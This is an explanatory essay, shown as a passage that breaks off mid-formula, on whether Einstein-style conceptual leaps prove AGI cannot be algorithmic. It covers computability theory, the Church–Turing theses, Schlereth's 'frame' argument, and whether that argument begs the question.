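# Do human conceptual leaps such as Einstein's show that AGI cannot be algorithmic? The argument and the charge of circularity

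## What do "algorithmic", "Turing-computable" and "begging the question" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial system that matches human ability across cognitive tasks. Today's AI systems run on digital computers, so everything they do is algorithmic. Some authors argue that this limits them, because people sometimes form concepts that their earlier theories did not contain, as Einstein did when he replaced Newton's universal time with a time that depends on the observer's motion. They claim that no algorithm could do this, so AGI cannot be purely algorithmic. Critics answer that the argument begs the question, because nobody could know that algorithms are incapable of such leaps without first knowing that human thought does something no computer can do.

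Most of the terms in this dispute come from mathematical logic in the 1930s, and some well-known philosophers have got them wrong in print. "Begging the question" comes from the study of fallacies.

### Turing machines

In the 1930s a "computer" was a clerk who did arithmetic by fixed rules, and businesses, governments and research establishments employed many thousands of them. The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to describe exactly what such a clerk could do, because he hoped to show that no method based on fixed rules could settle a certain problem in logic. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, replaced the clerk with an imaginary machine.

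The machine has an endless paper tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite set. A head sits over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. A finite table of rules determines, from the current state and the symbol under the head, which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

*Turing Machines* (De Mol, 2018) gives the table for a machine that adds two numbers. Each number *n* appears on the tape as a row of *n* + 1 ones, so zero is a single 1. A 0 separates the two numbers.

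| State | Head reads 0 | Head reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (does not arise) | write 0, move right, go to state 2 |
| 2 | write 1, move left, go to state 3 | keep the 1, move right, stay in state 2 |
| 3 | keep the 0, move right, go to state 4 | keep the 1, move left, stay in state 3 |
| 4 | (does not arise) | write 0, move right, halt |

To add 3 and 4, the machine starts on the leftmost of four 1s, with a 0 and then five more 1s to the right. It erases the first 1, moves right until it reaches the 0, and replaces it with a 1. Then it moves back to the left end and erases one more 1. Eight 1s remain, which stand for 7. The six rules in the table don't refer to 3 or 4, and they will add any two whole numbers.

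In mathematics, a function assigns one output to each input. A function is Turing-computable if a single Turing machine can work out its value for every input in finitely many steps. Turing put no limit on the length of the tape or on the time. De Mol points out that some Turing-computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide.

Printing one particular output is much easier. For any finite string of symbols, even the text of a physics paper, there is a Turing machine that prints it, because a designer who has the string can write it into the machine's rule table. Single yes-or-no questions are just as easy. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one, either stops eventually or runs forever. If the question is whether it stops, one trivial machine always prints "yes"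 and another always prints "no", so one of them is right, even if nobody can tell which. The claim that no Turing machine could produce some particular text is therefore always false. To have a chance of being true, the claim must cover an unlimited range of inputs or add a condition on how the machine reaches its output, for example that nobody built the answer into it beforehand.

The adding machine can only add. Turing then treated a rule table as a finite list of symbols, which can be written on a tape. His universal machine starts with another machine's table on its tape. It looks up the rule that fits the other machine's current state and symbol, writes out the resulting situation, and repeats. With the right table on its tape, this one machine can do anything any Turing machine can do. Apart from its finite memory, almost every modern digital computer is a universal machine in outline.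 Giving Turing machines more tapes, a tape with more dimensions, or a free choice between permitted moves does not enlarge the set of functions they can compute.

### A function that no Turing machine computes

Some programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, which of the two will happen. No Turing machine can do this, and the proof is short. This is the version in Hamkins and Nenu (2024), *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*:

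1. Suppose that a program H solves the problem. Given any program and any input, H gives a correct verdict, "halts" or "does not halt", after finitely many steps.
2. Use H to build a new program, Q. When Q receives the text of some program P, it runs H to find out whether P would halt if P received its own text as input.
3. If the verdict is "halts", Q goes into an endless loop. If the verdict is "does not halt", Q stops at once.
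4. Now give Q its own text. If Q halts on that input, then H's verdict was "halts", and so Q loops for ever. If Q does not halt, the verdict was "does not halt", and so Q stops.

Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist. The logician Stephen Kleene gave this argument in a 1952 book, and the phrase "halting problem" first appeared in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Textbooks usually credit the argument to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu found that the paper doesn't even contain the word "halt". Turing proved the same kind of result for some closely related problems.

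The theorem shows only that no single method is right in every case. Many methods are right in a great many cases, and a program consisting of the instruction "print 1 and stop" will obviously stop. Running the program and waiting handles half the problem. If the program halts, we will eventually see it halt, but if it doesn't, we will wait forever without ever being justified in answering "no".

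The halting function is not unusual in having no program. All programs can be put in a numbered list, but the functions from strings of symbols to strings of symbols cannot. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, calls the proof a basic diagonalization argument. There are therefore more functions than programs, and most functions have no program.

### Three theses that are easy to confuse

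The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine, Turing's model of the clerk, can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following fixed rules step by step. It is also named after the American logician Alonzo Church, who reached an equivalent claim independently. Logicians call this kind of step-by-step procedure an effective method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023) lists four conditions for one. The method must consist of finitely many exact instructions and give the result in finitely many steps. A human being must be able to carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil, and it must demand "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity" of that person.

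The last condition matters a good deal here. A thesis about work that needs no insight cannot settle what insight is able to do.

As a claim about calculation by rule, the thesis is about as secure as an unproved claim can be. Several logicians defined such calculation in ways that looked quite different, but their definitions all picked out the same functions. Nobody has found a calculation by rule that a Turing machine cannot do. Whether the thesis can be proved is disputed. Turing thought that it rested in the end on appeals to intuition, while Saul Kripke and others have tried to derive it mathematically.

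The physical Church–Turing thesis is the stronger claim that no physical process can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. It covers gases, black holes and brains as well as clerks, and its truth depends on the laws of nature. Fox therefore argues for it from physics, on the grounds that quantum mechanics appears to govern everything, a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. Whether the thesis is true is still an open question.

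An imaginary device, the accelerating Turing machine, shows why the Church–Turing thesis does not entail the physical one. It takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for the second, a quarter for the third and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps within two moments. To find out whether a given program halts, it writes 0 on an answer square and then simulates the program. If the simulated program stops, the machine changes the 0 to a 1. After two moments the square holds the correct answer. Perhaps nothing in nature could work like this, but if something did, the physical thesis would be false and the Church–Turing thesis would be unaffected, since no clerk can do infinitely many sums in two moments. The agreement among the logicians' definitions doesn't establish the physical thesis either, because the logicians were all trying to define what a person can calculate by rule.

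A third claim, the computability of mind, is that some Turing machine could reproduce everything that human cognition does. The Church–Turing thesis does not entail this either, for much the same reason. It covers only what people can do by following rules with pencil and paper. People also recognise faces, have hunches and propose theories, and it would take a further argument to show that these abilities consist of rule-following.

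John Searle wrote in 1992 that, given Church's thesis, it follows "trivially" that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. Jack Copeland, criticising that passage in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, replied that this does not follow, even if the brain can be explained scientifically or works in steps. A completed neuroscience might still need functions that no effective method can calculate. Copeland calls this mistake the Church–Turing fallacy. It is easy to make. In the Brains Blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a contributor to an encyclopedia of the philosophy of science describes being astonished to find a clear example in their own printed entry on artificial intelligence.

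The physical thesis bears more directly on whether the mind is computable. If the thesis is true and human cognition is an entirely physical process, then the mind computes no function that a Turing machine cannot compute. Anyone who holds that the mind does compute such a function must therefore reject either the thesis or the premise that cognition is entirely physical. The mind could still be computable if the thesis is false, because the uncomputable process might be an exotic one elsewhere in the universe.

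### "Super-Turing" and "algorithmic"

A system is super-Turing if it can compute at least one function that no Turing machine can compute. Such computation is also called hypercomputation. The accelerating machine would be super-Turing because it would compute the halting function.

Human thought would be super-Turing only if people could compute, correctly for every input, some function that no Turing machine can compute. Speed alone is not enough, since a Turing machine with enough time can also factor the large numbers that quantum computers could factor efficiently. Nor is outstanding skill enough, because a chess player who beats every existing program has shown the limits of those programs, but not of Turing machines in general.

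A process is "algorithmic" in the technical sense if some Turing machine could reproduce it, whether or not anyone ever wrote out the rules or could understand them. This is wider than the everyday sense, in which an algorithm is a recipe that somebody has written down.

Neural networks running on digital computers are algorithmic in this sense. A network is a large collection of simple units joined by links with numerical weights. During training, the computer repeatedly adjusts these weights to improve the network's output, so no programmer chooses them one by one. But every operation is still arithmetic on numbers with finitely many digits. The computer multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed formula. In training, it uses another formula to calculate how much to change each weight. A clerk with enough paper and time could do all of it. Chatbots that choose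 their words partly at random normally get their random numbers from another algorithm. Pineda (2019) states in *The Mode of Computing* that artificial neural networks, as engineers actually build them, are Turing machines.

The words "on a digital computer" matter because digital computers round numbers off. In 1971 Fred Abramson described a variant of the Turing machine in which a single square can hold any real number, with all its infinitely many digits, and he proved that such machines can compute more than ordinary Turing machines. A network whose weights had unlimited precision might do the same.

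Pineda also believes that brains understand the symbols they handle, which Turing machines cannot do. This claim about meaning and consciousness may be right, but it would not make the brain super-Turing in the sense defined here, which concerns only the functions a system can compute.

### Two senses of "AGI"

For this argument, AGI means human-level ability, so the standard is what people can do, with all their errors and blind spots. Fox, for example, counts a machine as intelligent if it is on a par with any human in many, if not all, intellectual activities.

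"AGI" can also mean something much more demanding, a system that performs optimally on every possible problem. A four-step proof shows that no algorithmic system could be an AGI of that kind if the problems include deciding whether programs halt. But this result has little bearing on human-level AGI. Nobody has shown that humans can solve the halting problem either, so a machine could fail at it and still match people at everything they do. Anyone who proves that the optimal system is impossible and concludes that human-level AGI is too has switched between two meanings of "AGI".

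### Begging the question

In everyday English, "to beg the question" often means to raise a question. In logic, it means to support a conclusion with a premise that one could accept only by already accepting the conclusion. This fault takes two forms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a standard example of each.

In the first form of begging the question, the premise restates the conclusion in different words. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century logician, illustrated this with the argument that unlimited freedom of speech must benefit the state, because it is in the community's interest for everyone to have perfect liberty to express their sentiments.

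In the second form, the premise differs from the conclusion, but only the conclusion can justify it. Descartes gave the example of a believer who trusts the Bible because it is the word of God, and believes that God exists because the Bible says so. Writers on fallacies call the two forms equivalence and dependency. Some critics dispute this division, and *Wilson On Circular Arguments* (1998) disagrees with one of these critics.

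Both arguments are valid. Whately's premise and conclusion are the same claim, so if the premise is true, the conclusion must be too. But the argument gives someone who doubts the conclusion no reason to accept it.

Real disputes are seldom this clear. Someone might argue that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder. All sides agree that murder is wrong, but they disagree about whether execution is murder or justified killing. A person who doubts that execution is wrong will doubt that it is murder on the same grounds, so the argument assumes what it needs to show. The arguer can fix this by finding a reason to class execution as murder that does not depend on its being wrong.

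Whether an argument begs the question therefore depends on where the support for its premise comes from, so the same words can be circular in one case and not in another. "Every coin in this purse is silver, so this one is silver" begs the question if the speaker knows about the purse only from having examined each coin, including this one, but it is a good argument if the speaker knows from the mint's records. An argument that begs the question may still have a true conclusion. Whately's reasoning was empty, but free speech may well be good for the state.

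## How does the argument from Einstein run, and who has made it?

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No algorithm can make a conceptual leap, that is, form a concept or theory that the earlier theory did not contain.
2. Humans have made conceptual leaps.
3. An AGI must be able to do whatever humans can do.
4. Therefore no AGI is purely algorithmic.

The first line is the impossibility premise, and the second is the human premise. The reasoning is valid. If people make leaps and an AGI must match people, then an AGI must make leaps. By the impossibility premise, nothing purely algorithmic can make them, so an AGI cannot be purely algorithmic. Some authors define AGI as an algorithmic system, so they state the same conclusion as "AGI is impossible".

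The impossibility premise and the human premise together entail that some human thinking is not algorithmic. Suppose that Einstein's thinking in 1905 was algorithmic. Then some Turing machine, given the same books and conversations as input, could reproduce it, including the moment when he gave up universal time. That machine would have made a conceptual leap, which the impossibility premise rules out. So if both premises are true, no computer could reproduce Einstein's thinking, however much time and memory it had, and the computability of mind is false. The third line only extends this result to AGI.

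That third line also sets a higher standard than it seems to. Very few people have done anything like what Einstein did, and many would call a machine human-level if it matched a competent but unoriginal physicist. A defender can reply that ordinary people also form new concepts, if less famous ones, and that Einstein is only a vivid example. The human premise is hard to deny in the everyday sense of its words, so most of the dispute is about the impossibility premise.

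### Schlereth's frames

Max Schlereth began publishing a detailed version of the argument in 2025, posting on the discussion site Hacker News as mmschlereth. In *AGI Hits a Structural Wall* (mmschlereth, 2025), he wrote that no amount of scaling would get AI past certain barriers, one being that nothing can compute a new cognitive structure from within an existing one. Three days later, in *The Infinite Choice Barrier* (mmschlereth, 2025), he called AGI "provably impossible" as people traditionally conceive it and offered the step from Newton to Einstein as a historical analogy.

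His central term is "frame", which means a finite set of symbols, Σ, and a set of rules for using them, R. On his view, an algorithmic system always works inside its frame. It can combine its symbols in any way the rules permit, but it cannot produce a symbol outside Σ or build a new frame whose symbols or rules go beyond the old ones.

Schlereth's main example is a machine that knows only Newton's physics. To convert one observer's measurements into those of another moving at speed *v*, the machine replaces each position *x* with *x* − *vt* and leaves the time *t* unchanged. However many times it applies this rule, *t* will be the same for every observer. In Einstein's theory, the conversion changes the time as well. Schlereth argues that if "relative time" is not among the machine's symbols, the machine cannot produce the concept, and will go on computing inside Newton's frame without ever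 recognising that the solution lies outside it.

This is right about deduction. In Newton's theory, all observers share one time, and a consistent theory never implies that one of its own claims is false. But the example does not settle whether an algorithm can do more than deduce consequences from its starting theory.

In June 2025, answering critics under the name ICBTheory in *AGI is Mathematically Impossible 2*, Schlereth added that neither an algorithm nor human logic can find a path from Newton to special relativity, because there isn't one. He imagined little Albert in 1880 asking his physics teacher how long he would have to stay at high speed to look as grown up as his elder brother, and the teacher asking whether he had been drinking. Fast travel would actually keep Albert younger, but the story still illustrates what Schlereth means by a frame. The question sounds like nonsense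 to someone who takes universal time for granted, so careful reasoning from that assumption is unlikely to raise it.

Two more of his examples come from outside physics. In one, a program that optimises a failing media company misses the solution, which lies in real estate. Presumably the company's buildings are worth more than its business, and selling them isn't among the options of a program set up to improve the business.

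The other concerns decisions that have no stopping rule. A wife asks her husband whether she has gained weight. According to a summary of Schlereth's first paper by mita, in *AGI is Impossible [Paper Summary]*, the machine evaluates an honest answer, a skilful dodge and an affectionate change of subject, but each option raises further questions about tone, timing and the couple's history, so the calculation never converges. A person simply answers. Schlereth argues more generally that an algorithm computes a conclusion, while a person decides and acts even when logic and data are insufficient, though he allows that the decision may be wrong.

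This is the weakest of the examples. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that ChatGPT just gives an answer, and Schlereth replied that he had meant a stylised illustration of a class of situations. But a program can do what the husband does by considering replies for two seconds and then giving the best one it has found. It may choose badly, as he may. If a decision counts even when it is wrong, an algorithm can easily decide without a guarantee. The Einstein example does not have this problem, because Einstein's new concept turned out to be good.

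Schlereth accepts that, if his premises are right, human thinking is not purely algorithmic. When another commenter suggested that humans have some kind of algorithm for working out what is true, he replied that whatever they have "cannot possibly be something algorithmic". He also wrote that physical laws obviously allow more than algorithmic cognition, which in effect denies the physical Church–Turing thesis. One can argue from frames without holding this view. *No Fixed Frame Is Enough* (2026), a self-published essay, argues that no fixed explanatory standpoint is ever enough, but concedes that this applies to humans and machines alike, because a person's standpoint at any moment is fixed too.

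Schlereth (2025) also offers mathematical proofs of the impossibility premise, as do Mappouras and Rossides (2025) in *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*. According to *Will AI Succeed?*, one side of a planned debate book, no proof that cognition is uncomputable is yet as generally accepted as the halting theorem.

### Einstein and Popper on discovery

The intuition behind the argument is much older, and Einstein himself expressed it. In *Principles of Theoretical Physics*, his inaugural address to the Prussian Academy of Sciences, Einstein (1914) said that the theorist must discover general principles and then deduce conclusions from them. He thought that school prepares people well for deduction, and that anyone intelligent and hard-working enough will succeed at it. But for discovering the principles, he said, there is "no method capable of being learned and systematically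 applied". The scientist has to find them by noticing general features in large bodies of fact.

Einstein had an example from the physics of his day. Max Planck's quantum hypothesis had shown that classical mechanics breaks down for sufficiently small masses. Physicists had worked hard to find principles to replace it, but in 1914 they still had none. Einstein compared their position to that of astronomers before Newton.

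Einstein put the point more strongly in 1918, in *Motives for Research*, a speech for Planck's sixtieth birthday. The physicist's supreme task, he said, is to find the elementary laws from which everything else follows by deduction, and "there is no logical path to these laws". He held that only intuition, resting on a sympathetic understanding of experience, can reach them.

In *On the Method of Theoretical Physics*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1933, Einstein (1934) called the basic concepts of physics "free inventions of the human intellect". He argued that Newton's mechanics and general relativity both agree with experience to a large extent, though they rest on essentially different principles. If the shared observations logically implied one set of principles, those observations could not also be compatible with a rival set. He concluded that nobody can deduce the foundations of mechanics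 from experience.

A strong version of the argument starts from the fact that observations are finite in number, while a law of nature covers endlessly many cases, and several laws can fit the same observations. Anyone who arrives at a law has therefore added something that the data did not contain. Deduction cannot supply this addition, because the conclusion of a valid deduction never goes beyond its premises. If a machine can only deduce, it cannot supply the addition either.

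The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, quoted Einstein's 1918 remark and agreed that there is "no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas". He thought that every discovery contains an irrational element or a creative intuition.

By logic, Popper meant the study of justification, which asks, for example, whether a statement contradicts other statements and whether anyone can test it. He left the question of how ideas occur to people to empirical psychology, which might well find a mechanism, so he was not claiming that no algorithm could have new ideas. An algorithm also need not be a logical method in Popper's sense. A program that strings mathematical symbols together haphazardly and prints whatever happens to form an equation derives nothing from data, and none of its steps justifies the next, but it is still an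 algorithm. Such a program would be useless for physics, but it shows that "no logical path" and "no algorithm" are different claims, and the impossibility premise needs the second.

Einstein also qualified his own remarks. In the 1918 speech he said that, at any given moment, one theory had always proved decidedly superior to its rivals, so in practice the phenomena do determine the theory. The editors' *Introduction to Volume 7* of his collected papers identifies his criteria for superiority as the simplicity and logical strength of a theory's foundations. At Oxford he went further, saying that physicists could arrive at the laws by looking for the mathematically simplest concepts and the links between them. He said that the simplest laws for a four-dimensional space-time with a certain kind of geometry give his theory of gravitation, and that the simplest laws for a certain kind of field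 in that space-time give Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism in empty space. He thought theorists could hope to succeed because there are only a "limited number" of simple possibilities.

That sounds rather like instructions for a search, although it leaves out how to choose the space-time to start from. Einstein had begun the same lecture by advising his audience to watch what theoretical physicists do rather than listen to what they say about their methods.

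### Post's missing theorem

Einstein and Popper were not writing about machines. The American logician Emil Post was, and he had a theorem. Post (1944), in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems*, concluded that mathematical thinking "is, and must remain, essentially creative". His reasoning, put in terms of programs, goes like this:

1. Number all the programs that print whole numbers. Consider statements of the form "program *k* never prints the number *n*". Some are true and some are false.
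2. Let F be any machine that prints statements of this form, and only true ones.
3. Write a new program that runs F. Whenever F prints "program *n* never prints the number *n*", the new program prints *n*. It prints nothing else. This program has a place in the numbering too, say number *v*.
4. Now take the statement "program *v* never prints the number *v*". If F printed it, program *v* would print *v*, and F would have printed a falsehood. So F never prints it. But in that case program *v* never prints *v*, which means that the statement is true and F has missed it.

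A mathematician can add the missing statement to F's output, but the enlarged machine will miss another. Post made this point in 1941, as quoted in a 2018 profile of him in the review Inference: "once the machine is made we could prove a theorem it does not prove". The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose later argued from Gödel's closely related theorem that minds are not machines, though ICBTheory insists that Schlereth's argument is different.

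Post's theorem supports the argument from Einstein less than the word "creative" suggests. The statement that F misses uses the same vocabulary as the statements F prints, so finding it takes no new concept. Post also showed that a fixed mechanical procedure can find this statement from the rules of any such F. The procedure cannot tell whether F prints only truths, and Post said that he had no general method for this.

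Post also didn't think that people escape the limits of computation. In the same 1944 paper, he wrote that the methods covered by the unsolvability proofs seemed to be "the only instruments at man's disposal". He had already written in 1936, according to the profile in Inference, of a fundamental discovery about the limits of the mathematical power of *Homo sapiens*. He seems to have thought that no fixed system of logic can complete mathematics, whether a person or a machine uses it.

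### Lady Lovelace's objection

The oldest form of the worry is about originality in general. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the Engine had no pretensions to originate anything, and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Her objection complements Einstein's remarks. If a new theory needs something that the data do not contain, and a machine has only its data and its program, then whatever is new in its output seems to come from the programmer.

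Turing replied in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the Turing test. He thought the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to expect more of machines, but that this did not mean no machine could do more. He then considered two possible meanings of the objection.

Lovelace's objection might mean that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work was not simply the growth of a seed planted in him by teaching, or the effect of following well-known general principles. The objection might also mean that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing said that machines surprised him all the time, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He suggested that people who think otherwise assume that anyone who has a fact in mind sees all its consequences at once.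 That assumption is wrong, because much of mathematics consists of working out the consequences of what is already known.

Turing's reply about surprise is correct but weak, because dice also surprise people and nobody thinks dice can come up with a theory. His question about seeds and principles is harder to dismiss. Einstein also had teachers and books, and it is not obvious how he or anyone else could tell by introspection that his idea did not grow out of them by some regular process. Turing had not shown that it did, but he asked what entitles people to be sure that it didn't.

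Later in the paper Turing proposed building a machine that learns much as a child does, and he expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. Neural networks fit this description well, and some of their results are hard to reconcile with Lovelace's remark if it means that a machine can do only what people already know how to do. *No Fixed Frame Is Enough* reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an eighty-year-old problem in geometry. No one knew the steps of the disproof beforehand, so no one could have ordered the model to carry them out.

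A defender of the argument from Einstein can grant all this, because the impossibility premise concerns new concepts, and someone can refute an old conjecture with existing ones. The same essay draws a similar distinction when it says that the frontier of mathematics consists of the frames in which people can pose questions, and that easily produced proofs do not move it.

### Why the argument attracts people

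We can write down the six rules the adding machine uses to add two numbers, but nobody can write down the rule that Einstein followed. A clerk could not carry out the instruction "Give up the assumption that is causing the trouble", because it doesn't specify which assumption to give up, and identifying that assumption was much of Einstein's work.

The way physicists present their theories strengthens the impression. Einstein remarked that logical deduction takes up almost the whole of any theoretical treatise. A textbook on relativity states a few principles at the front, followed by page after page of derivation that a machine could check. It may include only a paragraph of history or an anecdote about where the principles came from, so their discovery, the part that matters most, looks sudden and unexplained.

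But people cannot write down the rule by which they recognise a friend's face either, and hardly anyone concludes from this alone that no computation could recognise faces. Programmers who train a neural network usually cannot state in plain words the rule it has learned, although the network is algorithmic by construction. Much of the argument's appeal comes from the everyday sense of "algorithm", but the impossibility premise depends on the technical sense, in which nobody has to know the rules.

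Turing made a similar point with an example in the 1950 paper. He had put a small program on the computer at Manchester that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for a number they had not tried.

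## Why is the argument called circular, and is the charge fair?

When Schlereth, posting as ICBTheory, presented his second paper on Hacker News in June 2025, many readers asked how he knew that people are not algorithms, which must be true if people are generally intelligent and no algorithm can be. One reader asked whether the human brain transcends mathematics or whether humans are not generally intelligent. Another wrote that the headline was nonsense unless he could prove that "humans exceed the Turing computable". According to a further comment, it would be enough to name one function that people can compute and no Turing machine can, but Schlereth didn't offer one.

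Schlereth mentions the idea that the world might itself be an algorithm, then says that this is not among his paper's questions. A commenter called kelseyfrog quoted the passage and called it a dodge. The criticism is fair, because Schlereth can't stay neutral here. If the world were an algorithm, Einstein would have been part of it, and an algorithm would have produced relativity.

### The objection step by step

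The commenters did not set out their objection formally, but it comes to this:

1. Suppose that the mind is computable.
2. Then some Turing machine, given everything Einstein had read, heard and seen, could reproduce his thinking in 1905.
3. That thinking included a conceptual leap. (This is the human premise.)
4. So an algorithm can make a conceptual leap, and the impossibility premise is false.
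5. Therefore anyone who accepts the human premise and asserts the impossibility premise has already denied that the mind is computable.

The impossibility premise, the human premise and the computability of mind cannot all be true, but logic alone doesn't show which is false. Schlereth rejects only the computability of mind, while his critics reject only the impossibility premise.

Suppose a reader is undecided about whether the mind is computable. Once she has followed the first four steps, she should be just as undecided about the impossibility premise, since it is false if the mind is computable. Simply assuring her that no algorithm can make a leap gives her no further reason to believe it. This is what the critics mean by calling the argument circular.

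Several critics wrongly told Schlereth that he would have to disprove the Church–Turing thesis. That thesis could be true even if Einstein's thinking was uncomputable. Schlereth has to deny that the mind is computable.

Other critics claimed more than they needed to. When ICBTheory posted *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)* in July 2025, a commenter replied that the human brain proves that general intelligence is possible in a physical system, and that there is no particular reason why another physical system couldn't have it too. But the brain is a counterexample to an argument about algorithms only if a computer could do what the brain does. Another participant pointed out that an uncomputable mechanism in humans would fit the facts equally well. The charge of circularity is only that Schlereth has given no reason to believe his premise, and a critic can say this without knowing whether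 the brain is computable.

### Schlereth's reply

Schlereth answered in the June discussion that he did not need to explain how people make leaps. He thought it "absolutely sufficient" to prove that algorithms cannot make them and to point to the evidence that humans have made them quite often. Someone asked whether those two claims contradict each other. They do only if one also assumes that the mind is computable.

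Much of this reply is right. The argument is valid, and it is not circular in form, because neither premise restates the conclusion the way Whately's premise about free speech did. Schlereth is also right that he doesn't need to supply a mechanism, since people knew that birds could fly long before they knew how.

Some arguments of the same form are good. Mathematicians have proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three exactly equal parts. If a draughtswoman can do this with any angle we give her, she must be using something else, perhaps a marked ruler, and we can be sure of this without watching her work. The proof uses algebra, and someone can check it without having any opinion about which tools she uses.

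This example shows that the critics asked for too much. They wanted proof that humans exceed Turing machines before they would consider the argument. Schlereth wouldn't need to prove that first if he could prove independently that no algorithm can make a leap, because that proof and Einstein's discovery would together show that humans exceed Turing machines. The critics can fairly ask only for a reason to believe that no algorithm can make a leap, one that a person could accept without already believing that minds are uncomputable.

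The example also contains a warning for Schlereth. The theorem rules out only exact trisection. With compass and straightedge, one can divide an angle into three as accurately as one likes, so if the draughtswoman's angles are right only to within the width of a pencil line, she may have no other tools. Likewise, a proof about algorithms is relevant only if Einstein did exactly what it rules out. If the proof is about a machine that has only Newton's symbols and rules, it applies to Einstein only if he had nothing else either.

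### Where the circle is

One commenter on the July post compared its claim to saying that birds fly but planes are impossible, because flying is mathematically impossible. Someone in 1850 might have argued that no mechanism heavier than air can fly, that birds are heavier than air and fly, and that birds are therefore not mechanisms. This argument is valid, and whether it is circular depends on why he believed the first premise.

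If he had calculated from the laws of mechanics that no arrangement of moving parts could lift its own weight, his argument would not be circular. The existence of birds would be a good reason to check the calculation, but he could have made it without any opinion about what birds are.

Or he might argue from past failures, since everyone who has built a flying machine has crashed it and the only heavier-than-air things that can fly are animals. But if birds are mechanisms, then mechanisms have been flying for millions of years, and he has left out all those successes. He can justify that only if he already knows that birds are not mechanisms, which is what he set out to prove.

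The bare argument from Einstein has the same fault. Its premise is that no algorithm has ever made a conceptual leap. But people made the famous leaps, and the two sides disagree about whether human thinking is algorithmic. If it is, then an algorithm made Einstein's discovery, and the premise is false. Only someone who has already rejected the computability of mind can say that no algorithm made it. This is the dependency form of begging the question, in which only the conclusion can justify the premise.

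Even the conclusion that human thought is uncomputable would not be enough to justify the claim that no Turing machine could make a conceptual leap. A program might still arrive at new concepts by some other route, much as planes fly without flapping their wings.

A defender could avoid circularity by arguing only from machines that engineers have built. Historians could check, without a theory of the mind, whether any digital computer had made a conceptual leap by a given date. But this argument would be weak, because the impossibility premise is about every possible Turing machine, and existing programs are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of those.

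Another way to protect the impossibility premise is to define "conceptual leap" to exclude anything an algorithm could have produced. The premise is then certainly true, but the human premise becomes the claim that Einstein did something no algorithm could have done, which is no longer an obvious fact of history. The dispute has only moved from one premise to the other, as it does in the capital punishment argument if "murder" means wrongful killing. No single meaning of "conceptual leap" makes both premises of the argument from Einstein obvious, but someone who switches between the everyday meaning and the strict one may easily think that both are.

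The June discussion contains a small example of this circularity. A reader said that they felt generally intelligent, so general intelligence was clearly possible. Schlereth, posting as ICBTheory, replied that the reader's "nuanced, subtly ironic and self referential" phrasing clearly suggested that the reader was not a purely algorithmic entity. Another participant asked how that follows. It would follow only if no algorithm could write like that, and Schlereth gave no reason to think so. The fact that people write like that supports his claim only if we already assume that people are not algorithms.

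Schlereth doesn't rely only on such examples, though. In his LessWrong post, written under the name mmschlereth, he starts with a theorem about algorithms and discusses people at length only near the end, where he says that they sometimes transcend the limits of algorithms in ways that "appear non-algorithmic". In a later paper, Schlereth (2025) claims to prove those limits from computability theory, information theory and the theory of algorithmic complexity, and he has since added a version that the proof-checking program Coq has verified. Coq's check guarantees that the theorems follow from the stated assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for every algorithm or that the theorems apply to what Einstein did. The charge of circularity fails if one of these proofs establishes the impossibility premise, but otherwise Schlereth is left with the example of Einstein and the charge is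 fair.

The charge of circularity does not apply to every argument that minds are uncomputable. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) sets out one based on Gödel's theorem. Like Post's reasoning, it relies on a true statement that a given machine misses, but it adds that a person can see that the statement is true. The argument assumes that an idealised person never endorses a false statement of the relevant kind, or is at least entitled to trust the system in question. It also assumes that the person can follow the reasoning about that system, and that one fixed machine has to account for everything the person can do. These assumptions may be false, and mechanists reply that real people make mistakes. But they concern mathematical reliability and insight, and one can discuss them without first deciding whether minds are computable.

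The argument in Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* is also not circular. They argue that AGI cannot succeed because nobody can perfectly model a system as complex as the human brain. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) objects that they show only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, and that AGI may not need a perfect model. If that is right, their argument does not show that AGI is impossible in principle, but it still does not assume its conclusion.

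### The leap as evidence

A defender might give up the claim of proof and say only that Einstein's discovery is evidence for a super-Turing mind. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely on the first than on the second. So the leap is evidence for a super-Turing mind only if such a mind was more likely to make it than a computable one. Let S be the hypothesis that human minds are super-Turing, C the hypothesis that they are computable, and L the observation that people have made conceptual leaps. Bayes' rule says how much L should change the odds:

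P(S given L) / P(C given L) = P(S) / P(C) × P(L given S) / P(L given C)

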